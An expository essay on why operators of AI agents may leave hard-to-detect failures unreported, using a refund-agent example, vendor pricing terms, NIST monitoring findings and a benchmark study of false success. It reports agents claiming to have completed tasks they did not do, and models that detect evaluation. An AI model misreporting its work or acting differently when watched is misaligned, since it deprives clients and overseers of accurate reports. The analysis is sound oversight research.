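# Why operators of AI agents may not report failures that are hard to detect

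## Who runs an AI agent, who pays, and what monitoring depends on

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools to take actions, such as looking something up in a database, sending an email, running a program or moving money. A chatbot's user has to act on its answer, whereas an agent can take those actions itself. Companies from banking to health care now use agents in important functions, and the agents increasingly act rather than just read. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, put the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

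Agents make mistakes, and tests before release do not catch all of them. Many proposals for governing agents therefore rely on the operator to monitor the agent while it works, record what goes wrong, and tell clients or regulators. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, treats humans' ability to monitor agents in real time and override them as a requirement of meaningful oversight.

The firm that monitors an AI agent often earns its money from the agent's finished work, so it loses money by reporting failures. This is an economic reason not to rely too heavily on the firm's monitoring. The risk that someone else will discover a failure can correct this incentive, but only for failures that someone else would notice.

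### The parties around a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle the thousands of refund requests it gets each month. When a shopper writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy, and either refunds the money or writes a polite refusal. Then it closes the request.

The shop buys refund handling as a service from a software company. That company is the operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the agent and answers for its work. The shop is the client because it pays the operator. A developer supplies the AI model and may never hear about the lamp. The shopper is an affected third party, who has no contract with the operator but loses money if the agent gets the case wrong. A regulator, here probably a consumer-protection authority, can set rules for everyone involved but sees little of what happens inside these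 firms unless somebody tells it.

One firm can hold several of these roles. A developer may operate agents built on its own model. A shop with its own engineers could run the refund agent in-house. It would then be an operator with no client, so the reports that matter would be those it makes to its shoppers and the regulator.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent (not necessarily an AI), who knows more about how the work is going. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the theory to AI, treating the AI system as the agent and its user as the principal. He concludes that the usual remedies, including monitoring, might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. In the refund case, the problem is between the firm that runs the AI and the firm that pays for it. The theory arguably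 fits that relationship better, because software companies clearly pursue revenue. In the published version of the article, Kolt (2026) acknowledges that there is only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest, which is the main cause of agency problems among people.

### What counts as monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field in March 2026. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of an AI system that is at least partly in operation.

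Monitoring differs from testing before release, which takes place in a controlled setting and cannot reproduce the variety of real use. An agent can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and Rao and colleagues mention cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated. A refund agent that handles every sample request correctly may still make a mistake when a real shopper returns half of a discounted bundle.

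The border with auditing is less clear. One participant in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and the document leaves that as an open question. For the argument here, what matters is who does the looking. An operator monitors its own agent, while an outside auditor comes in and forms a separate judgement. (The word has a looser use too. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses "post-hoc auditing" for any reconstruction of what an agent did. When the operator does the reconstructing, that is still monitoring in the present sense.)

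*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends incident reporting as a way for regulators to learn about harms that have happened and risks that nobody anticipated, but somebody has to notice a harm before it can be reported. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) compares who has access to what information. Public incident databases get only what people publish or volunteer, while governments can demand information. Developers and the firms that deploy the agents have the activity logs and the full system that produced them, but each holds its own data separately.

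A monitoring regime is a set of rules or contracts under which safety depends on observing deployed agents and reporting the findings.

### Five steps, most of them in the operator's hands

Monitoring an agent takes at least five steps. Someone has to observe what the agent did, recognise that something went wrong, record it, disclose it to someone outside, and act on it. For example, if the refund agent pays $80 for the broken lamp when the shop's policy allows $60, someone has to see the payment and recognise that it exceeds the limit before anyone can record, disclose or act on the error.

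The result looks fine because the shopper gets a friendly message and the request shows as closed, but the agent had earlier consulted an outdated copy of the policy. This kind of failure seems to be common. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), many agent failures do not stand out in the final output but do show in the trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the agent did. The operator has the trajectory. The shop can see $80 leave its account, but it has no particular reason to look at this payment rather than any other.

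To recognise that an $80 refund is wrong, someone has to know the right answer. Rao and colleagues list the lack of "ground truth", meaning reliable correct answers to check against, as a barrier to monitoring. After deployment, such answers often arrive late, cost a lot, or never exist. The operator can choose whether to pay a person to redo a sample of the refunds by hand.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that many developers and deployers do not keep logs for long, because of the cost of storing and processing them or because of their privacy policies. Sometimes the logs are never created. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, civil-society groups and academic institutions, found that current software frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need to monitor their agents. An operator that deletes its logs every month, even for good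 privacy reasons, also deletes any evidence of failures they contain.

Unless a contract or a law requires disclosure, the operator chooses whether to disclose a failure, and being good at the earlier steps does not guarantee that it will. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that if an automatic failure detector is cheap enough to run on every trajectory, a firm could use it to find the failing runs and quietly drop them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that something similar already happens in cyber insurance, where firms bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. Expecting firms to do the same with AI failures is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

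*Act.* This is the first step that involves people other than the operator. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The operator can repair the agent, the shop can correct its accounts, and the regulator can demand changes, but the shop and the regulator can act only if they have heard about the failure. Often nobody acts. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) observes that even when monitoring turns up anomalies, the process typically stops at detection.

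Surfacing a failure means looking for it, recognising it and telling someone who can act on it. When a failure leaves little trace outside the operator's systems, all three depend on the operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends extending to AI agents an old principle from human organisations, the separation of duties, under which no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action. An operator that does the work, checks it and reports on it fits that principle poorly.

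### What practitioners told NIST

The evidence in NIST AI 800-4 comes from three online workshops and a review of 87 papers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that deals with AI testing and standards, held the workshops in April and May 2025. One of the first two had 33 experts from federal agencies, the other had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the last workshop had 157 participants. These figures add up to 216, though the document gives the total as over 250. The center's staff sorted what they had heard and read by theme.

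They ended up with six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- security: is it safe against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to the relevant rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

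The $80 lamp falls under functionality. All six categories describe something to measure, and none covers whether the firm doing the measuring passes the result on. That question appears in a short passage on "Incentives and Organizational Culture", among the difficulties that affect every kind of monitoring.

Rao and colleagues report that participants described a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that some parties have reason to shield "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information" from disclosure. One participant pointed out that monitoring features need customers who will pay for them. Another asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Drawing on the literature, Rao and colleagues add fear of legal exposure and the protection of trade secrets as reasons not to disclose. They also describe paperwork as an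 obstacle, citing a participant who complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a simple field study.

The workshop document is good evidence that people who work on monitoring see an incentive problem, but weak evidence of how often operators keep quiet about failures. Its quotations are anonymous and near-verbatim, taken from notes, and it does not record how many participants agreed with any of them. The workshops also took place in spring 2025, early in the spread of agents.

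Most of the difficulties in NIST AI 800-4 concern firms' ability to monitor their systems, not their willingness. Firms lack standards, correct answers to compare against, trained staff, and compatible logs. If these gaps fully explain unreported failures, better tools will fix the problem, and the tools are improving. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the AI company Anthropic cut the extra computation for one of its real-time safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on what that check flags. But if operators stay silent because silence benefits them, a more efficient detector helps only those who already wanted to know. The economic argument is about this second possibility, and the NIST material doesn't show which is more common.

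### The case for catching failures in real time

The strongest reason to monitor AI agents is that they take actions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) calls for automated systems that track an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or hand over to a human. It argues that agents need new forms of failure detection because they can change things in the world, and that the level of need depends on the stakes of their actions, whether those actions are reversible, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do. It cites safety-critical industries as evidence that failure detection can reduce harm, and calls for technical research and regulatory guidance to address gaps in how these systems are designed and evaluated.

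The refund agent deserves close monitoring by these criteria, even though it only handles refunds for lamps. Partnership on AI counts access to personal and financial data as high-stakes and classes financial transactions as irreversible. This reasoning makes sense, because if the operator's software stops the $80 payment before it goes out, nobody needs to report anything, and everyone is better off, including the operator.

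Someone has to pay for the detector. The same report acknowledges that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of deploying the agents, which are already high, and leaves open "whether market and policy incentives will support its adoption". Ten months later Srikumar, its first-named author, gave a partial answer in the article with Nguyen, which says that decisions about what to monitor are at present "driven by engineering budgets rather than risk profile". This is a judgement by two close observers, not a survey result, but it fits the worry about incentives, because operators set their own engineering budgets. Even when a well-funded detector hands over to a human, that person usually works for the operator and faces the same choice about whether to tell the client.

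### An example with numbers

Some arithmetic makes that choice easier to see. Every number in what follows is invented, and comes from no real firm.

The refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month, and the shop pays the operator $1 for each one the agent closes. This is a completion payment, which is due when a task counts as done, whether or not the agent did it correctly. The agent gets 500 of the 10,000 requests wrong.

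In 300 of these, the failure is visible, meaning the client or another outsider will probably notice it soon without the operator's help. For example, a shopper who never gets a promised refund will complain. In the other 200, including the overpaid lamp, the failure is subtle, meaning outsiders will probably miss it or notice it only late or at high cost.

The discovery probability *q* is the chance that someone other than the operator finds a failure the operator has not reported. In this example, *q* is 0.9 for a visible failure and 0.05 for a subtle one. Reporting a failure costs the operator *R* = $10, which includes the $1 fee it refunds, $4 for the repair and $5 in expected lost business, since a client who hears about failures may go elsewhere. The operator loses *S* = $40 if it says nothing and someone else finds the failure. The expected cost of keeping quiet about one failure is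 therefore *q* × *S*.

| | Visible failures | Subtle failures |
|---|---|---|
| Number per month | 300 | 200 |
| Discovery probability *q* | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Cost of reporting one (*R*) | $10 | $10 |
| Expected cost of silence about one (*q* × *S*) | $36 | $2 |

An operator that cares only about money will report the visible failures, because hiding them costs more than three times as much as reporting them. It will hide the subtle ones, because reporting all 200 would cost $2,000 a month and hiding them costs $400 on average. That saves $1,600 for a firm that takes in $10,000.

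The value of 0.05 is a stronger assumption than it looks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when many copies of an agent run from one specification, a single flaw can repeat identically across all of them. The 200 subtle failures might all come from one outdated policy document. Someone will almost certainly discover at least one of them, and might then look for the others. So *q* has to include the chance that discovering one failure leads to the discovery of others, and it stays low only if the shop treats each wrong refund as a one-off.

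### The argument in five premises

The general argument does not depend on these particular numbers. It runs as follows:

1. The client pays the operator for completion, not for correctness.
2. Some failures are visible only to someone who looks for them.
3. Reporting a failure costs the operator more than silence does when discovery is unlikely.
4. The operator decides how hard to look.
5. Neither the market nor the client supplies the missing detection.

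If all five hold, a monitoring regime will report visible failures, miss subtle ones, and invite its readers to take silence for safety.

The argument holds even if the operator is honest and the AI makes only ordinary mistakes, without deceiving anybody. Premise 3 is about an operator that knows of a failure and considers whether to mention it. Premise 4 is about an operator in an easier position. It never checks a sample of refunds, so it knows of no failure to mention, and every report it sends to the shop is true as far as it knows.

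Premise 1 matters less than it may seem, because the fee is only $1 of the $10 that a report costs in the example. Without the fee, a report would still cost $9, compared with $2 for silence. Real contracts do vary on this point, but paying for correct work would help mainly because somebody would then have to check whether the work was correct, which raises *q*. Premise 5 seems the most open to doubt. A shop that compares its payments with its own refund policy every month could find the $80 lamp without any help, and whether clients make such checks is a question of fact.

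If nobody checks, the shop sees a reassuring report. The operator discloses 300 failures, and outsiders can expect to come across about 10 of the others, so the known failure rate is 3.1% when the true rate is 5%. The shop can't tell from the report that there were another 190. Public data on agent failures have the same problem on a larger scale. One workshop participant told NIST that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours spectacular failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 336 public records of agent failures compiled by employees of a company that sells agent-security products, cautions against treating such selected disclosures as rates of failure in deployment. A regulator who found no entries for refund agents would learn very little about how often those agents fail.

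## Payment for completed tasks and payment for correct work

The invented operator of the refund agent earned $1 for each request the agent closed, whether or not it handled the request correctly. Intercom, a real company that sells customer-service software, charges a similar amount, $0.99, for each customer question its AI agent, Fin, resolves. Unlike the invented operator, Intercom promises that clients pay only for results. Whether that promise contradicts premise 1 depends on who decides whether there has been a result, and how.

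### Four ways to pay for an agent's work

A client can pay for how much it uses an agent, regardless of the results. Salesforce (2025) introduced a price of $0.10 for each action its Agentforce agents take, such as updating a customer's record. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* gives the example of an agent that answers "Where is my order?" in two actions, one to identify the customer and one to fetch the order, for $0.20. Salesforce counts the actions and bills the client for them. It charges as much for issuing a wrong refund as for issuing a correct one, although it described this price as aligning cost with business outcomes. Salesforce earns more if the agent needs more actions to undo its mistake.

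Payment for completed tasks, as in the invented example, requires a rule for when a task counts as complete. The vendor normally writes this rule, and it may, for example, count a task as complete if the customer doesn't respond for a day.

Payment by verified outcome requires a person or program to judge whether the work succeeded. That judgment depends a lot on what the judge can see and who employs the judge.

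A client could also pay based on later results, for example only for refunds that still look correct after the shop's accountants have closed the month. Payment then depends on later events, which the client's own books usually record. The vendor waits longer for its money and carries risks it can't control. Some prices only look like this kind of payment. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, charges $1 for each sales lead its agent recommends. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* points out that the charge is the same whether or not the lead ever buys anything.

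### What four companies count as a resolution

Intercom, Zendesk, HubSpot and Salesforce all sell agents that answer customers on a client's behalf. Each company is the operator, as in the refund example, although the client shares the work by writing some of the agent's instructions. The table compares their 2026 terms for an ordinary support conversation. The terms come from the help pages of Zendesk, HubSpot and Intercom's agent, Fin, and, for Salesforce's Help Agent, from Martin's interview with Salesforce senior vice-president Prasad Raje in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*.

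| | Price | What triggers the charge | Waiting period | Who or what verifies | If the customer returns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin (Intercom) | $0.99 | Fin answers, and the customer confirms or asks for no more help | 24 hours, if the customer says nothing | The customer, by a reply or by silence | Intercom cancels the charge if the customer asks for help in the same conversation |
| Zendesk | About $1.50 to $2 (unofficial) | The agent answers, the customer asks for no more help, and the conversation passes a check | 72 hours | A language model that evaluates the text | The description of the charges has no rule for this |
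| HubSpot | $0.50 | The agent shares a source or performs an action, and no qualifying handoff to staff follows | 72 hours | Nobody; the rule settles it | The status stays as it was |
| Help Agent (Salesforce) | $2 | At least two turns, no negative final feedback, and no move to staff unless the final feedback is positive | 2 hours for messages, 10 minutes for voice | The customer, by feedback or by silence | Only what happened within the conversation counts |

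The Zendesk prices come from The Pricing Conundrum, which took them from other websites in April 2026, before the current terms took effect. Zendesk refers clients to its sales staff for prices.

The two most common endings under Intercom's rule are probably a "confirmed resolution", where the customer writes something like "Ok thanks", and an "assumed resolution", where the customer just leaves. The latter includes customers who leave because the answer annoyed them, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands them over to staff. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's list of what it does and doesn't charge for, Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved, and charges for it, when a customer asks for a person but gives up without providing information that Fin is set to collect first. It charges nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies.

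Until March 2026, Intercom charged $0.99 only for conversations that Fin resolved alone. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that clients were having Fin do most of the work on, say, a disputed transaction and then pass it to a person for confirmation. Intercom now charges the same amount when Fin carries out a procedure that the client designed to end in such a handoff. The fee therefore depends less on whether the customer's problem is solved, since Fin only has to finish its own part. But Intercom also no longer loses the fee when a client has a person confirm Fin's work, and that person might notice an $80 refund that should have been $60.

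Zendesk comes closest to payment by verified outcome. Since May 2026, a large language model has evaluated each conversation that Zendesk's agent handles alone, after 72 hours without a message from the customer. If the model judges that the agent resolved the request, Zendesk records a "verified resolution" and charges for it. Otherwise, it records a "contained resolution", which is free. In a press release, Zendesk called every resolution it charges for "independently confirmed". However, TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reported that the model is Zendesk's own, so it may be independent of the agent but not of Zendesk. Clients can at least see how each conversation was classified and why.

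The same update changed the success rate on clients' dashboards. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automated resolution rate used to count only verified resolutions and now counts contained ones too. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 50 pass the check, 20 fail it but count as contained, and 30 go to staff. The rate would be 50% under the old formula and 70% under the new one, though the agent works no better. Zendesk warned clients that the rate might rise, and the dashboard still shows the two groups separately. But a manager who passes on only the combined rate is counting as successes 20 conversations that failed Zendesk's own check.

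### When the shop pays for the $80 lamp

Suppose the shop uses Fin, and the shopper with the broken lamp writes in at 10 a.m. on Monday. Fin makes the same mistake as before and refunds $80. If the shopper replies "Ok thanks", that counts as a confirmed resolution and the shop owes $0.99. If she doesn't reply, it counts as an assumed resolution at 10 a.m. on Tuesday and the shop owes the same amount. Intercom would cancel the charge if she came back for more help, but she has no reason to, because she was refunded $20 too much.

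The other rules also result in a charge, but at different times. Salesforce would charge after two hours of silence, provided the conversation had at least two turns. HubSpot would charge on Thursday, because the agent performed an action and nobody took over. Zendesk would also charge on Thursday unless its language model flagged a problem. If the model receives only the conversation, as Zendesk's description suggests, its input would include a polite request and a prompt refund but not the $60 limit, which is in a policy document that neither the shopper nor the agent mentioned.

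The rules differ more when the agent makes the opposite mistake. Suppose it wrongly refuses the refund and the shopper gives up, then gets angry and returns to the conversation on Friday. Intercom removes the charge, even if the billing period has ended. Under HubSpot's rules as of June 2026, the status became final on Thursday, so a later complaint or request to speak to a person doesn't change it. Intercom's rule covers only a return to the same conversation, so by its wording the charge stands if the shopper phones the shop instead.

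Salesforce's rule relies only on what happens in the chat. Martin asked whether someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor counts as a successful resolution, and Raje answered that the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next". If a client disputes a charge, Salesforce can provide transcripts to verify that it applied the rules correctly. A transcript would show whether the lamp conversation met the definition of a resolution, but not whether $80 was the right amount.

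In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, the client bosbeest (2025) reviewed 40 support tickets involving Fin from a four-week period. Intercom's system had marked 16 as resolved by Fin, but bosbeest judged that Fin hadn't solved 9 of them. (That leaves 7 of 40 resolved by Fin, or 17.5%, not the 12.5% given in the post.) Sixteen tickets from one unhappy client are very weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. The complaint does point to a specific cause, which is that Intercom still counts a ticket as resolved by Fin when a staff member steps in after Fin's answer and the customer hasn't asked for help. Intercom had announced a few days earlier that it would not bill for such conversations, but then told bosbeest that the announcement was wrong.

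### Why pay for completion can reduce checking

What the operator is paid for also affects how it spends its effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) develops the theory for workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A well-known example is a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores and who therefore spends less time on whatever the tests leave out.

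A simple version, which leaves out the part of their model about risk, takes a few lines. The operator puts effort *a* into completing tasks and effort *c* into checking them. It earns *b* for each unit of completion and nothing for checking, but it has some motive of its own to check, *m*, such as pride in its work or the hope of repeat business. Its net gain is

*b·a* + *m·c* − (½*a*² + ½*c*² + *k·a·c*).

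The part in brackets is the cost of the effort. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two tasks get in each other's way, for instance because the same engineers do both. The operator increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two conditions, *a* + *k·c* = *b* for completion and *c* + *k·a* = *m* for checking. As long as neither effort falls below zero, the solution is

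*a* = (*b* − *k·m*) / (1 − *k*²) and *c* = (*m* − *k·b*) / (1 − *k*²).

The pay rate *b* has a minus sign in the formula for checking, so higher pay for completion means less checking. With *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, a pay rate of 1 leads to 0.67 units each of completion and checking. At a pay rate of 2, completion rises to 2 units and checking drops to zero. The operator is as honest as before and its own motive to check is just as strong, but checking now takes too much effort compared with the work that earns money.

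Holmström and Milgrom concluded from this that the best contract may be a flat wage with no bonus if the unmeasured task is essential and the worker would do some of it without a bonus. Salesforce charges a similar flat fee, $125 per user per month, for agents that help a client's own staff. A flat fee gives the vendor no reason to favour completing tasks over checking them, but also no strong reason to do much of either.

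The model needs some adjustment for AI agents, because they don't get tired. Completion and checking compete instead for engineers' time, the computing budget and managers' attention. Stripe, Intercom's payments company, published an interview with Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, titled *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. She said that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates". She meant this as a good thing, and the focus does help with many failures.

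*k* can also be negative, in which case checking makes completion easier and higher pay for completion leads to more checking. This is plausible for failures that make customers complain, since every customer who asks for a person costs Intercom $0.99. If an engineer finds out why they complain, Intercom can charge for more conversations. Finding the overpaid lamps won't have this effect, because Intercom already charges for those conversations. Payment for completion should therefore encourage an operator to look for visible failures and discourage it from looking for subtle ones.

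### How far the vendor's income follows the client's benefit

O'Reilly argues that outcome pricing makes the vendor care whether the agent works. When Intercom launched Fin in 2023, potential clients hesitated to pay for something that might fail. She told Stripe that under the price Intercom chose, "We now carry a lot of the risk", because worse performance means less revenue. In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1 for every conversation to charging $0.50 for each one its agent resolves. At the 65% resolution rate HubSpot claims, 1,000 conversations that used to cost $1,000 now cost $325, and HubSpot can earn more from them only if the agent resolves more. A vendor that charges by usage doesn't have this incentive.

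This is a good argument, and its strength depends on how well the vendor's test distinguishes good work from bad. Suppose correct work always earns the fee *f*, and wrong work still earns it with probability *w*. The vendor then gains *f* × (1 − *w*) by turning one wrong result into a right one. If only discovery by an outsider cancels the fee, then 1 − *w* is the discovery probability *q*. With Fin's price and the invented values from earlier, avoiding a visible failure is worth $0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 cents, to the vendor. The shop loses the same $20 on the lamp when the failure is subtle, but avoiding that failure is worth only $0.99 × 0.05, or about 5 cents, to the vendor.

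Intercom is fairly open about the limits of its test. O'Reilly said that it relied on "basic rules" to decide whether a resolution was successful, and she expected that AI would soon judge whether the customer got what they needed. (Stripe's introduction to the interview says that clients pay only when a customer confirms the answer. Intercom's help pages contradict this, so even a business partner can misunderstand what counts as an outcome.) A check like Zendesk's should catch more of the failures that show in the conversation, such as an answer to the wrong question. The Pricing Conundrum doubts that such a check can tell a satisfied customer from one who quietly gave up. The check also can't detect an overpayment without access to the policy.

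Economic theory on contracts for AI depends on measurement in the same way. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) starts from the problem that a vendor paid per token, a small unit of text, can save money by quietly using a cheaper model. It proposes contracts that pay according to an automatic quality score instead, and works out how to set the payments when the client doesn't know the vendor's costs. Such a contract can make better work profitable, but only if the improvement raises the score.

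### Operators that work for themselves

If the shop runs the refund agent in-house, nobody pays a completion fee, and the shop itself loses the money on each $20 overpayment. Two hundred overpayments a month would cost it $4,000, so it would gladly pay someone $1,000 to find them. Premise 1 therefore fails for errors like this, and the shop has a sound incentive to look for them.

A firm that runs its own AI agent has good reason to look for errors that hurt the firm, but much less reason to look for errors that hurt its customers. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund, the shop is $60 better off until the shopper complains. To find such cases, the shop would have to pay for the search and then pay the refunds it owed.

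Even when the firm bears the loss, the person in charge of the agent may not. Suppose the shop's head of customer service gets a bonus based on the share of requests that the agent closes without staff. Having her team check a sample of refunds would lower that share, and the overpayments they would find come out of another department's accounts. Her bonus is a completion payment within the firm. It is hard to know how many managers work under such targets, but they are easy to set when a dashboard shows the resolution rate.

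Holmström and Milgrom's theory fits the head of customer service better than it fits a software company, because it was written about employees. It also suggests giving the easily measured work and the hard-to-measure work to different people. The shop could keep paying her bonus and have someone in finance, on a fixed salary, check refunds against the policy.

### How common outcome pricing is

There are no good figures on how common payment for results is. Fisher (2026) wrote in *HubSpot Joins the Outcome-Based Pricing Revolution* that it was "gaining ground". Gulrajani noted in *Zendesk Bets on AI That Solves, Not Just Deflects* that specialist agent vendors had billed by resolution for years. These are the impressions of people who follow the market, and press reports can exaggerate what is new. TechRadar called Zendesk's 2026 pricing a "pioneering move", but Zendesk had begun charging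 per automated resolution in August 2024.

The available numbers come from vendors and don't measure how much agent work is paid for by outcome. Intercom said in March 2026 that more than 7,000 teams used Fin, and HubSpot said that more than 8,000 customers had activated its agent, though some of them may use it little. The Pricing Conundrum cites over 29,000 deals for Salesforce's Agentforce, but those clients could choose among several kinds of price. All of these products handle customer service or sales, so the numbers are little evidence of how clients pay for agents that write software or process invoices. The Pricing Conundrum predicts that outcomes will determine only part of the price for such broader work.

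Premise 1 doesn't depend much on these figures, because a client who pays by the action or by the month isn't paying for correctness either. An exception would be a contract that requires someone to check the work against the right answer before the client pays. Large clients may negotiate such terms privately, but none of the four companies' published rules for support conversations requires that check.

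## What makes an agent's failure hard to detect

A wrong result can come to light after the client pays, even if no contract requires anyone to check the agent's work first. A shopper may complain, or an accountant may find a payment that makes no sense. According to premise 2, however, some failures come to light only if someone looks for them. Researchers have found many such failures in tests, but they know much less about how long these failures stay hidden in real use.

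### Hard for whom, by when and at what cost

How hard it is to detect the overpaid refund for the lamp depends on who is looking. The shopper doesn't know about the $60 limit, so can't tell that the refund exceeded it. The shop's accountant would spot the mistake within a minute of opening that payment, but it is one of thousands. A short program that compared every refund with the limit would find it overnight.

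So subtlety is relative to an observer, a time and a cost. For a given outsider *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the chance of finding the failure by a certain date without spending more than a certain amount. A failure is subtle if *q*ᵢ is low for every outsider, given a date early enough to be useful and an amount they would actually spend. The discovery probability *q* combines these chances. If the outsiders search independently,

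*q* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ).

Suppose the chance of noticing the failure is 1% for the shopper, 3% for the accountant and 1% for the regulator. Then *q* is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.05, the value in the earlier example. Adding another person with a 1% chance barely changes *q*, and changes it even less if everyone relies on the same friendly message from the agent. One program with a 95% chance of noticing the failure is enough to make it visible.

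Failures that are hard to detect can be frequent and large. The hypothetical refund agent produces 200 a month, whereas an agent that wipes a shop's customer database presumably does so very seldom, and everyone knows within the hour. A bookkeeping agent's one-cent error may stop the accounts from balancing, but the accounts still balance if it puts a $300,000 purchase under the wrong tax rule. *q* can also be low when nobody is hiding anything. The refund agent recorded the $80 it paid, and the operator truthfully told the shop that the request was closed. Deliberate concealment lowers *q* further.

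### Five ways to go unnoticed

Some failures are hard to detect because they look like success. For example, a programming agent might repair a web page so that it works and passes every test, but the repair might also let anyone who types in the right address download customers' invoices.

Some failures are hard to detect because their effects appear late. If an agent renews a firm's insurance but leaves out one warehouse, the firm may not find out until that warehouse floods three years later.

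The harm can also be spread thinly across many people. An agent that rounds 100,000 shoppers' refunds down by 40 cents each costs them $40,000 in total. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that the firms that provide and deploy an AI system may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects. If they can't, detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected, and these shoppers have very little reason to report a 40-cent loss.

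Sometimes the victim knows about the harm but can't trace it to the agent. For example, if a recruiting agent misreads the dates on a job applicant's CV and she is rejected as a result, she gets the same message as other unsuccessful applicants and can't tell that the agent made a mistake.

The lamp is an example of a failure that favours the person who would otherwise complain. Giving the shopper more time or a better complaints form won't help.

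### Goods that buyers can't judge afterwards

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, introduced the idea of a credence good, whose quality the buyer can't judge without considerable expense, even after receiving it. A buyer can see a lamp's colour before paying and find out how bright it is at home. But a patient whose surgeon removes her appendix will feel the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, so she has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary.

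Refund handling has qualities of all these kinds. The shop can compare prices before it signs a contract, and within a month it will know how fast the agent replies. The correctness of the refunds is a credence quality unless somebody pays to check it, and it stops being one if checking becomes cheap enough.

The usual worry about credence goods is whether a seller who knows the truth will tell it, and economists have run market experiments on that question. A mechanic who recommends new brakes, for example, has usually looked at the old ones. But the operator of an AI agent may know no more about a particular refund than the shop does, so it would have to find out what happened before it could report a failure.

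### How often agents claim success falsely

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents produce a false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the records show it did not. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated his reservation and refunded $686 to his card, but the database has no record of this.

Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Advani collected 9,876 trajectories from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. It classed 1,730 of the conversations as failures.

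Advani then sorted the failures by the agent's last message, using two lists of word patterns. Phrases like "successfully" or "refund of $60" counted as claims of success, and phrases like "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" counted as signs of honesty. The 616 trajectories whose last message had a claim of success and no sign of honesty were labeled false successes. Another 753 were honest failures, and 361 were ambiguous because they matched both lists or neither. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5%.

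These patterns don't test whether the agent took the action it claimed. If an agent truthfully reports an $80 refund in a task that called for $60, the rule labels it a false success because the message contains a claim and the task failed. The label is broader than the airline example suggests, but it suits premise 2 because the lamp overpayment is this kind of failure.

False successes made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, or about 10% of all conversations in those two domains. Across all three domains, they made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Advani found that the model tended to use this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, when it could have looked up whether the action had.

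In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for things like email, payments and shopping. Some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the claim can be read there without searching for word patterns. Advani studied 1,879 failed runs with such a record, and in 75.8% of them the agent had recorded a success. This figure leaves out 1,042 runs, across the study's two agent designs, in which the agent stopped without recording anything. Counting those as failures too would lower the share to about 49%. The agents also used old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder).

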